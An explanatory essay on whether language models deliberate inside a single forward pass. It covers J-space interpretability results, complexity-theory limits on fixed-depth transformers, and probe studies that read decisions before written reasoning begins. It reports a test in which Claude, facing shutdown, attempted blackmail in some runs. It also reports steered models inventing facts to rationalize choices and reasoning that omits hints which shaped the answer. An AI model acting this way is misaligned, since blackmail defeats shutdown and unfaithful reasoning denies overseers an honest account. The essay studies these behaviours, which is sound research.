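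If the J-space is a workspace, one representation should also serve many purposes. The researchers replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, while number swaps never worked at normal strength. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words.

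### Tasks that ignore the swap

The Spanish passage experiment showed that a swap can change which language Claude names without changing the language it writes in. The full set of tasks shows more clearly which uses of the information depend on the J-space.

| Task | Normal result | With "Spanish" swapped for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
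| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence is inserted | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The pattern held across eight passages, although the language's name was in the readout about equally often for every task.

In another experiment, information about line length entered the J-space only when Claude needed it to answer a question. Claude continued a text whose lines were roughly equal in length. It broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Numbers appeared even more often when the researchers asked which letter the number starts with, although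 Claude then wrote only "F". When they swapped counts in the forties for counts in the sixties, these answers changed to 65 and "S", but the line breaks didn't move. Results were similar across eleven passages.

A third experiment tested an instruction that conflicted with a habitual response. Claude read a sentence that pointed to France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a well-known iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France. But when the task was to name a different country, the removal made Claude about five times as likely to name France by mistake. Removing another country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. Claude apparently needs this early representation to avoid the obvious answer, but not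 to give it.

These results are the best evidence so far that a language model handles the same information in two ways within one pass. They fit Sloman's example of a driver who once had to deliberate about a task and now does it automatically. Claude has had a great deal of practice at continuing Spanish text and breaking lines, but much less at giving the first letter of a line's length.

### What Claude loses without the J-space

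The researchers also tried suppressing the J-space as a whole. At every token, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the activation. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its internal reasoning without preventing it from saying the answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. Claude could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find the odd one out in a list, extract answers from a passage, classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. It did much worse at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. On these tasks it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact.

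This list doesn't divide neatly into routine tasks and reasoning tasks. Performance fell on trivia questions, which often need only one act of recall, and on translation, which is a common task for a language model. In all the tasks where performance held up, the answer was in the prompt or came from a short list of labels. The J-space may therefore matter most when Claude has to produce something specific that the prompt only implies.

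The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic processing in a language model could provisionally be defined as processing that doesn't need it. But this would make the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space true by definition. The claim is only informative if there is another way to identify automatic tasks, such as by how much practice the model has had with them.

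Suppressing the J-space hurt Claude's performance on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because Claude can read intermediate results, such as "21", from its written steps instead of having to hold them in the J-space.

The experiment's method may account for part of the difference. It does not remove the most likely next tokens, so it leaves 21 in place when Claude is about to write it as a step. When Claude has to answer at once, 21 is only an intermediate result, and the same procedure can remove it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that writing reduces the load on the J-space, but it may overstate the size of the reduction.

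### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the work. Their replies appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that Claude has a *privileged set* of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. A *privileged stream* would also be unified, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how its contents affect the rest of the network. A full *workspace* would also connect specialized modules and broadcast its contents to all of them.

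Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for a privileged set strong. They are less sure about a stream, partly because the lens selects directions that influence what the model says later, so we should expect those directions to have wide effects even if they have little else in common. The Anthropic researchers did find attention heads that specialize in copying J-space content between positions. Disabling the top 1% of heads by this measure cut the rate at which Claude reported an artificially inserted word from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it. But each head may carry only fragments of the J-space. As for the full workspace, the researchers say they have no evidence of distinct modules.

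The difference between a set and a stream matters for deliberation because, to compare two options, a system has to use what it has worked out about one to assess the other. Separate representations that each feed their own circuits couldn't support that comparison, even if they were easy to report.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers, were more enthusiastic and called the discovery a landmark. But in their first draft they objected that nobody had shown ignition in Claude, and that 25 concepts seemed a lot when people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The Anthropic researchers then ran further experiments, in which they filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. The activations reflected the proportions of the mixture in the early layers, but from about layer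 38 they settled close to one country or the other, even when the mixture was evenly balanced.

The additional experiments also gave a lower estimate of capacity. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained in the readout at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this suggests limited capacity, but say it's unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

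Ignition would make the J-space more like the brain's workspace, but it isn't evidence of deliberation. The competition between the representations of the two countries depends on the strength of the input, not the consequences of either option, just like the competition between fleeing and fighting in the winner-take-all network.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the evidence for an internal working memory compelling. Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the multilingual experiments worked. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

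On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suggests that Qwen may not need two steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. The questions that Qwen could answer may have been too easy to rule this out. For Claude, the difference in timing between the two swaps is evidence against this explanation. Even after the replication, though, the evidence for the sum and the couplet still comes only from models that outsiders can't examine in the same way.

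The basic readout is easier to reproduce. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On a version of the spider prompt, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This shows that the concept was present in Gemma, but not that the model used it. *J-Space* also notes that stronger ablations can damage Claude's coherence, so the separation between flexible and automatic tasks isn't absolute.

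### Flexible use without a comparison

Claude's J-space clearly provides *used intermediate results*. It also provides the best evidence so far of *free recombination* in a language model, because the same edit to "France" changes answers about several different subjects. However, most swaps outside the country questions failed.

There is also new evidence of *represented possibilities*. When the researchers showed Claude a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python, "Python" rose in the readout, but a probe that detected real Python code from activations outside the J-space hardly moved. Across four such properties, including verb tense and capitalization, the instruction to imagine typically shifted the readout by several standard deviations and the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the property shifted the probe by three to six standard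 deviations.

This is close to what Evans and Stanovich mean by decoupling, since Claude represented the supposition without changing its record of the facts. When researchers replaced Texas with California in the Dallas question, there was no sign of a separate record of the facts. However, the supposition here is just a label, and the experiment didn't test what Claude would infer from it.

Evidence that Claude *compared alternatives* is still missing. In the nearest experiment, Claude read a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but only the suitable one was strongly present in the readout, and swapping "repeat" for "switch" reversed the choice. So the J-space held a decision that affected Claude's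 answer. But Claude could produce the same result without comparing anything, by following a rule as simple as "repeat if happy, switch if sad".

The lens would also have trouble detecting a comparison if there were one. The researchers describe its output as a bag of concepts, with no indication of how they fit together. If Claude were choosing between a nine-hour train and a two-hour plane, the readout might contain "train", "plane", "nine" and "two", but it wouldn't show which number belonged to which option, and a comparison depends on that pairing.

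Claude seems able to hold two options at once. When the researchers told it to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals while copying an unrelated sentence, words for both appeared at the same token. When they replaced the animals with a calculation, the fruit and the computed answer rarely appeared together. At tokens where one appeared, the other also appeared 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Working out the consequences of one option might therefore displace the other, although Claude could still deal with them at different tokens.

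Some of the commentators already discuss the J-space in terms of deliberation. Dehaene and Naccache describe signs of hidden deception there as evidence of "a covert deliberation space", though they also say that a single pass through a transformer works only "in a reactive mode". Butlin and colleagues say more cautiously that models might use the J-space to weigh options against their goals.

In one deception test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it wrote anything, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed words connected with being tested. Its suspicion that the situation was staged therefore seems to have affected what it did. But Claude also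 wrote out its reasoning in these runs, so any weighing it did may have happened in the text. Nanda points out that the edit may have worked partly by changing what Claude wrote.

A swap could test more directly whether Claude compares options. Suppose Claude were asked which has more legs, (A) the animal that spins webs or (B) the animal that barks, and had to answer without writing any steps. It should choose A. If researchers then replaced "spider" with "bird" in the J-space, A would have two legs instead of eight, and a model that compares the two options should switch to B. None of the paper's swaps changed the consequences of one option while leaving a competing option in place.

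Whether a single forward pass contains both reactive and deliberative processing depends on how we define deliberation. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 thinking by working memory and decoupling. There is a fair case that the J-space serves as working memory, and there is some evidence of decoupling in it, so on their account Claude's layers may contain both types of processing. Sloman requires a system to build several structured possibilities and choose between them, and we don't yet know whether Claude's flexible processing does this. It does provide materials that deliberation would need, in a form that many parts of the network can use.

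Like any single pass, it fails the test of *open-ended duration*. The researchers note that Claude can deliberate longer only by writing something down and reading it back.

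## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

A standard transformer has the same number of layers for every problem, so some problems should be too long for a single forward pass. Complexity theory, which studies the time, memory and hardware that problems require, can make this precise with a version of the shell game. Someone takes a row of five cups, numbered 1 to 5, and swaps them two at a time. A player who gets only the list of swaps has to say where each cup ends up. A programmer solves the same problem when tracing code that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables.

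### One swap at a time, or in pairs

Suppose the list has eight swaps, which refer to positions in the row: 1↔2, 2↔3, 4↔5, 1↔4, 3↔5, 2↔4, 1↔3 and 4↔5. The obvious method is to update the row after each swap:

12345 → 21345 → 23145 → 23154 → 53124 → 53421 → 52431 → 42531 → 42513

Cup 4 ends up in the first position, cup 2 in the second, and so on. Each step depends on the row from the previous step, so n swaps take n sequential steps.

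A faster method is to combine neighboring swaps before knowing which cups are where. The first two swaps together always turn 12345 into 23145. Four helpers could each combine one of the four pairs at the same time, two could then combine those results, and one could combine the last two.

| Round | Results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23145, 52314, 14523, 32154 |
| 2 | 53124, 54132 |
| 3 | 42513 |

To combine 23145 with 52314, a helper takes the cups in positions 5, 2, 3, 1 and 4 of the row 23145. This gives 53124, the same row that the slow method reached after four swaps.

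The helpers still make seven combinations, but they need only three rounds. In general, n swaps take log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

A game needs even less if every move shifts the whole row around by some number of places. The order of the moves then doesn't matter, and a device that can add many numbers at once needs only the total. Swaps don't allow this shortcut, because their order matters. Doing 1↔2 and then 2↔3 gives 23145, while the reverse order gives 31245.

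### Shallow circuits

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits can solve these problems using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), where each gate can take any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow with the input length, but no faster than some fixed power of it, and the number of layers of gates has to stay the same.

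According to He and colleagues, TC0 includes multiplication, division, sorting and adding up a long list of numbers. A transformer layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a circuit with a few layers of gates can reproduce it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be reproduced by a circuit with a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that the limit results from the high parallelism that makes transformers practical to train, and that any architecture that scales as well will probably have similar limits.

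The proof assumes that the number of bits in each internal value grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to count across the whole text. If the number of bits doesn't grow at all, the transformer falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. AC0 circuits provably can't compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Real models don't match either assumption exactly, because they store numbers in a fixed number of bits but often add them at higher precision.

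The tree method puts the cup game in another class, NC1, whose circuits use gates with at most two inputs and can have a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a shuffle of five objects. If circuits of fixed depth could track five cups through any list of swaps, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The argument doesn't work for four cups, because their rearrangements break down into simpler parts that a fixed-depth circuit can handle by counting, so the four-cup game is in TC0.

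The cup game is therefore beyond a fixed-depth transformer only if TC0 and NC1 are different. Most complexity theorists think they are, but this still seemed to be unproved in early December 2026. He and colleagues call this the only unproved assumption in their paper, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), from November, also assumes it. AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory that month, including VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 are different, because both lie inside P.

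If the classes differ, the limit applies to typical lists as well as to a few awkward ones. He and colleagues consider lists of moves drawn at random from the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Suppose a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on these lists. Someone could disguise a difficult list by inserting a random rearrangement and its reverse between each pair of neighboring moves, adding a random rearrangement at each end, and merging these with the original moves. The new list would look random, but they could still work out the original answer from its result. By trying many disguises and comparing the results, a shallow circuit could solve every list. So under a slightly stronger version of the assumption, no shallow circuit can be right much more often than 1 time in 60 on long lists.

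### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought runs the network again for every token, so the limit from a fixed number of layers no longer applies in the same way. How much more it can compute depends on how the number of steps it writes grows with the input length n.

| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
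| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
| About n | Any task that requires tracking a fixed number of states, including the cup game |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A model that writes log n steps can't compute anything that a shallow circuit couldn't compute without them, even though the tree method needs only log n rounds. *LED* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, summarizes this result. It holds because so few tokens can form only a limited number of chains. For example, ten symbols that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 chains. A wide, shallow circuit could check all of them at once and find the one in which each symbol is what the model would have written at that point.

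With n steps, the model can use the slow method of writing out the row after every swap. Each pass then only has to find the latest row and the next swap, and apply the swap to that row. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a linear number of steps is enough for any task that a device with a fixed number of states can do by reading its input one symbol at a time. Tracking five cups is such a task, with 120 states, one for each possible order.

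The same paper shows that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P with a polynomial number of steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) reaches a similar result by having the model simulate a circuit. Each written token records the output of one gate, so T tokens are enough for a circuit with T gates, however deep it is.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the idea to school mathematics. They proved that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the steps. A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers directly would need its size to grow faster than any power of the input length, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

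These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't require the chain to be readable, since the model could write the row in a code that people can't read and gain just as much.

### Adding a few more layers

Another way to escape the limit is to let the number of layers grow. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for the cup game and any other task with a fixed number of states. It is also enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, which resembles following a long chain of facts.

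Extra layers are much more useful than the same number of written tokens because each layer updates every column of the network at once. One block of layers can carry out a round of the tree, combining thousands of pairs in parallel. A written token adds only one column and carries little information back into the network. The added layers can repeat the same block, so the result also applies to models that loop their layers.

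This makes the limit less restrictive in practice. A list of a million swaps needs only 20 rounds, and a model with 96 layers has almost five layers per round. The theory does not rule out such a model tracking every swap in a very long prompt without writing anything. It implies only that a model fixed at 96 layers will eventually fail as the lists get longer.

### How trained models do

He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of random moves from the set of 60 rearrangements. The models couldn't write intermediate steps, but during training they received the correct running result at every position. On long lists, a model with two layers tracked about the first 8 moves correctly, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

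All three models tracked far more moves than they had layers, so they must have combined moves in parallel. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled the number of moves they could track. The models that wrote out the result after every move made no errors on lists of up to 128 moves.

Models that wrote the result only once every few moves did no better than guessing, probably because training with fewer written steps gave them too little guidance to find a method for combining moves. Limited depth alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, since a four-layer network can learn to combine many moves in one pass.

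Depth also matters more than width when a model has to work out the rule for itself. In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) gave models ten successive states of a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A hidden rule set each cell's next value from its own value and those of the two neighbors on either side. None of the test rules had appeared in training. Transformers with four layers predicted the next state correctly 95% of the time, but the state after that only 40%, and states further ahead less than 25%. Adding layers helped considerably, up to about six, while widening the network helped little. Models that learned to write out the intermediate states were nearly perfect up to four steps ahead.

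Ordinary language models fail after far fewer moves than their depth should allow. He and colleagues described the 60 rearrangements to Qwen3 models as orientations of an object and listed what each rotation does from every orientation. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. The two-layer network trained for the task could track twice as many moves, so a lack of layers can't explain the Qwen3 models' failure. These models did equally badly on two other sets of rearrangements for which TC0 circuits exist. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight.

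*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a test with four kinds of problem based on how a program changes its variables. In the easiest kind, each variable keeps its initial value. In the other three, the program assigns new values, adds to current values, or swaps values between variables. The researchers proved that, if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, an idealized transformer can handle programs of any length for every kind except swaps.

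They then trained transformers with 275 million parameters directly on lists of 8 to 256 assignments. These models learned to handle constants and new values at those lengths but didn't fully learn swaps. Recurrent networks learned swaps perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, though they too made errors on longer lists.

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did well on constants and new values. On additions and swaps, all four fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. The theory doesn't explain the failure on additions, which are within TC0. It doesn't fully explain the failure on swaps either, because these reasoning models could in principle have written down the state after every assignment.

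One likely reason is that small errors accumulate. If a model updated the state correctly 99.9% of the time and never noticed a mistake, it would get through 1,000 updates without an error only 37% of the time. Smaller pretrained models, given the same problems in six formats, also did much worse when the variables were spreadsheet cells than when the problem resembled a common long-text test. A limit on depth would apply equally to both formats, so at least part of the difficulty comes from what the models have learned.

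### Long problems and hard choices

The theory bears most directly on the test of *open-ended duration*, which a forward pass fails by design. The theorems imply that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither a training method nor any practical increase in width can make up for this on every problem. Some problems need more serial steps as the input grows, and a network of fixed depth has to carry out the extra steps outside a single forward pass, for example by writing text.

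These results leave open whether a forward pass can deliberate about a small problem. Statements about TC0 are meaningful only as input length grows without limit, because for any single length a large enough circuit could store every answer. A choice between two trips, each with three stages, has a fixed size, so these results don't rule out making it in one pass. The unrolled chess program compares moves even though its depth is also fixed.

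Sorting is in TC0, so a circuit of fixed depth can pick the best of a thousand options once each has a score. Computing the scores is harder when each one takes a long series of steps that depend on the steps before. A single pass could therefore compare many options in parallel, but follow each for only a limited number of steps. Leela's look-ahead, which seems to end around the seventh move, is consistent with this.

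People have limits too. Few could follow fifty spoken swaps in their heads, and even with pencil and paper they would run out of time on a long enough list. If deliberation required success on inputs of every length, no person would count as deliberating. The relevant difference is that a person can spend longer on a longer list, which a forward pass can't do.

Writing gives a language model the same freedom, but a model that uses it isn't necessarily deliberating. A model that writes out the row after every swap needs each of those steps, and there may be thousands. Yet, as with a chain of facts, only one next step is correct each time, so the model has no alternatives to compare.

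## Decisions that can be read before the written reasoning starts

Many of the questions that reasoning models answer are short enough to solve in a single forward pass, though some are not. A model may therefore have settled on an answer before it writes anything, in which case the written reasoning would justify the answer rather than reach it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in reasoning models that can call tools (outside programs such as a weather service). In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model writes its reasoning, then either calls the tool or replies that it can't play music.

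### Predicting a tool call

The researchers tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, a tool call is the right choice in about 57% of cases. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The second benchmark, based on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), contains both simple requests that a tool can handle and requests that no available tool fits.

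Linear probes were trained to predict from the activations whether the model would end up calling a tool. Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case that ended in a call above a random case that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

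The probe's predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. Its first prediction matched its last more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning could have changed the outcome in some of the remaining cases.

### Steering the decision

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers averaged the activations for cases that ended in a call (μ₊) and for cases that didn't (μ₋). They steered the model by changing its activation h to h + α(μ₊ − μ₋), where a positive α pushes it toward a call and a negative α pushes it away. According to the abstract, this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each cell.

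| Decisions that flipped | When2Call | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pushed toward a call | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, pushed away from a call | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, pushed toward a call | 21% | 79% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, pushed away from a call | 11% | 58% |

A steering direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

The model often defended the new choice in its written reasoning. When pushed toward a tool call in the "Baby Shark" example, Qwen reasoned that the volume tool might be how to play the song, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed, and agreed on 161 of the decisions that flipped toward a call. In 108 of these, the model's new reasoning consisted mainly of invented facts, settings or user wishes. In 48, the model mentioned an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and dismissed it for weak reasons.

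When decisions flipped away from a call, by contrast, the reasoning mainly hesitated or wavered in 61 of the 88 cases on which the two judges agreed, and mainly invented support for the new decision in only four. The finding that models rationalize an imposed choice therefore applies mostly to pushes toward action.

### Which answers are readable early

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, also found that models' answers to ordinary questions could be read before the written reasoning started. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which had no special training in reasoning but wrote a chain of thought when prompted. Each question had two possible answers, and they applied the probes at the last token before the chain.

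| Task | Probe AUC across the five models | Gain in accuracy from writing, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 0.988 to 1.000 | 0.4 points |
| Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.2 points |
| Judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | 11.2 points |
| Deduce the order of several objects | 0.688 to 0.878 | 24.2 points |

The answer was hardest to predict in the deduction task, where writing generally helped most. We would expect this if the models worked out those answers while they wrote.

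Steering flipped answers more often than equally large changes in random directions did. One steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its wrong answer. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that statement. But in many of the flips, steering also damaged the reasoning more generally. A judge model labeled 108 of 200 randomly sampled wrong answers produced by steering as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

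Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its answers were much harder to predict in every task except anachronisms, and steering barely changed them, even for anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

In much larger reasoning models, too, how early the answer can be read depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the activations over the text so far, and compared them with another language model that was given only the text. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probes were accurate from the start, long before the text-only model could predict the answer. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved at similar rates,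 especially for DeepSeek-R1.

The probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1. In these responses, the model still sometimes went through every option before answering, but it backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step as in the others. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then switched at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. So at least some written changes of mind accompany real changes inside the model.

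### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Even a chain of thought that helps a model reach its answer may leave out part of what influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but justified this with arguments about the content and didn't mention the pattern.

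Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on reasoning models. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reports that the models mentioned only 25% to 39% of the hints they had demonstrably used. Cox and colleagues cite a rate below 20%. Both figures can be right, because the first is a range of averages for different models, and the rate for particular kinds of hint was often lower.

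Newer work compares what models write with what probes can detect. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that, before a model wrote any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would rationalize a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. The probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) identified 119 cases in which a model changed its forecast of a real-world event but didn't mention the change in its reasoning. A probe detected these changes.

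Written reasoning that omits an influence is an incomplete record, but it may still have contributed to the answer. Someone who hears that a professor favors option B may look harder for arguments for B, find some, and choose B because of them. Their account would leave out the professor, but they would still have deliberated, though in a biased way.

### A forecast of the answer

Being able to predict a decision doesn't show that the model has already made it. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather and a weather tool is available, anyone who reads the prompt can predict a tool call. A probe may likewise detect features of the question that make one outcome likely.

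Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off. They built 500 pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched the model from calling a tool to replying in text. A probe that detected only the verb would therefore predict the model's choice perfectly, even at a layer where the model hadn't yet used the verb to make that choice.

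Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues and of Cox and colleagues don't include this comparison. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) includes it for a task where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation.

| AUC for predicting the decision | Text of the prompt alone | Probe before any reasoning | Probe after reasoning |
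|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Version fine-tuned to decide immediately | 0.621 | 0.997 | No reasoning |

The method could clearly detect an early decision when there was one, as in the fine-tuned version. In the model that reasoned, the probe did little better than the text-only classifier until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning. The probe's late improvement may partly reflect a conclusion the model had just written. The result comes from one model and short synthetic conversations. In longer ones, the probe found a modest early signal that the text alone didn't explain.

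An early leaning inside the model can also be overturned. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the first model's leaning just before it gave its recommendation. In five of six runs that ended in "drive", the reading was still "walk". The sample is tiny and the readings depended heavily on how Jo worded the question, but if they were right, the model had not yet settled on its answer in those five runs.

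*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment as a lasting preference for one answer. For a yes-or-no question, the paper calculates δ = log P(yes) − log P(no) at each token, from the probabilities the model would give the two answers at that point. The model commits at the first token where δ favors its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and after which the preference never switches.

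By this measure, Qwen3-4B-Instruct committed to an answer about 26 tokens into its response when asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and stated the answer about 17 tokens later. When asked which of two sums was larger, it committed after only about five tokens. This may be because the larger sum can be estimated at a glance, while whether a sum is even cannot.

A correct early answer may not be stable. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, interrupted versions of Olmo-3-7B at different points in long addition problems and asked for the answer. The models were often correct before any reasoning, but became much less accurate once the reasoning began. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of runs in any condition had produced a correct answer that stayed the same at every later check. The models hadn't necessarily lost the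 answer, because the interruption may have caught them in the middle of a calculation.

In some cases, the written text seems to determine the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that a single token could suddenly make one final answer very likely in GPT-3.5's output. If sampling a different token would have led to a different answer, the answer can't have been fixed before the model started writing.

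### Whether steering implants a goal

Steering can change the choice, but it may do so by giving the model a new goal instead of changing a decision it has already made. A person who has decided to stay home may go out if someone keeps insisting, but this doesn't show how they first decided to stay.

The size of the push makes this a real concern. By Esakkiraja and colleagues' formula, α = 1 would move the average no-call activation to the average call activation, but they used values from 4 to 12, and up to 30 for GLM on BFCL. At α = 4, at most 16% of Qwen's decisions flipped when it reasoned first.

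Steering began before the model started writing and continued as it wrote. At the strongest setting, 26% to 62% of Qwen's decisions flipped with reasoning turned on, compared with 18% to 29% with it turned off. If steering reversed a decision that was already in place, we would expect it to work at least as well when the model acted immediately. The difference suggests that much of the effect builds up as the model writes.

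Gong and colleagues' experiment looks more like an edit to an existing decision. With reasoning turned off, they added the average difference between the two kinds of request once, at the last token of the prompt. This made the model call a tool for every "discuss"-type request in their held-out pairs. However, they had selected pairs in which the verb controlled the decision. In more realistic conversations, the same edit turned 70% of text replies into tool calls.

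The rationalizations don't show whether the model had already decided, because people also defend choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many then explained why they had chosen it. They made up these explanations afterwards, but they had still compared the faces before choosing. Likewise, a model that defends a choice imposed by steering can rationalize, but its ordinary reasoning may still help it decide.

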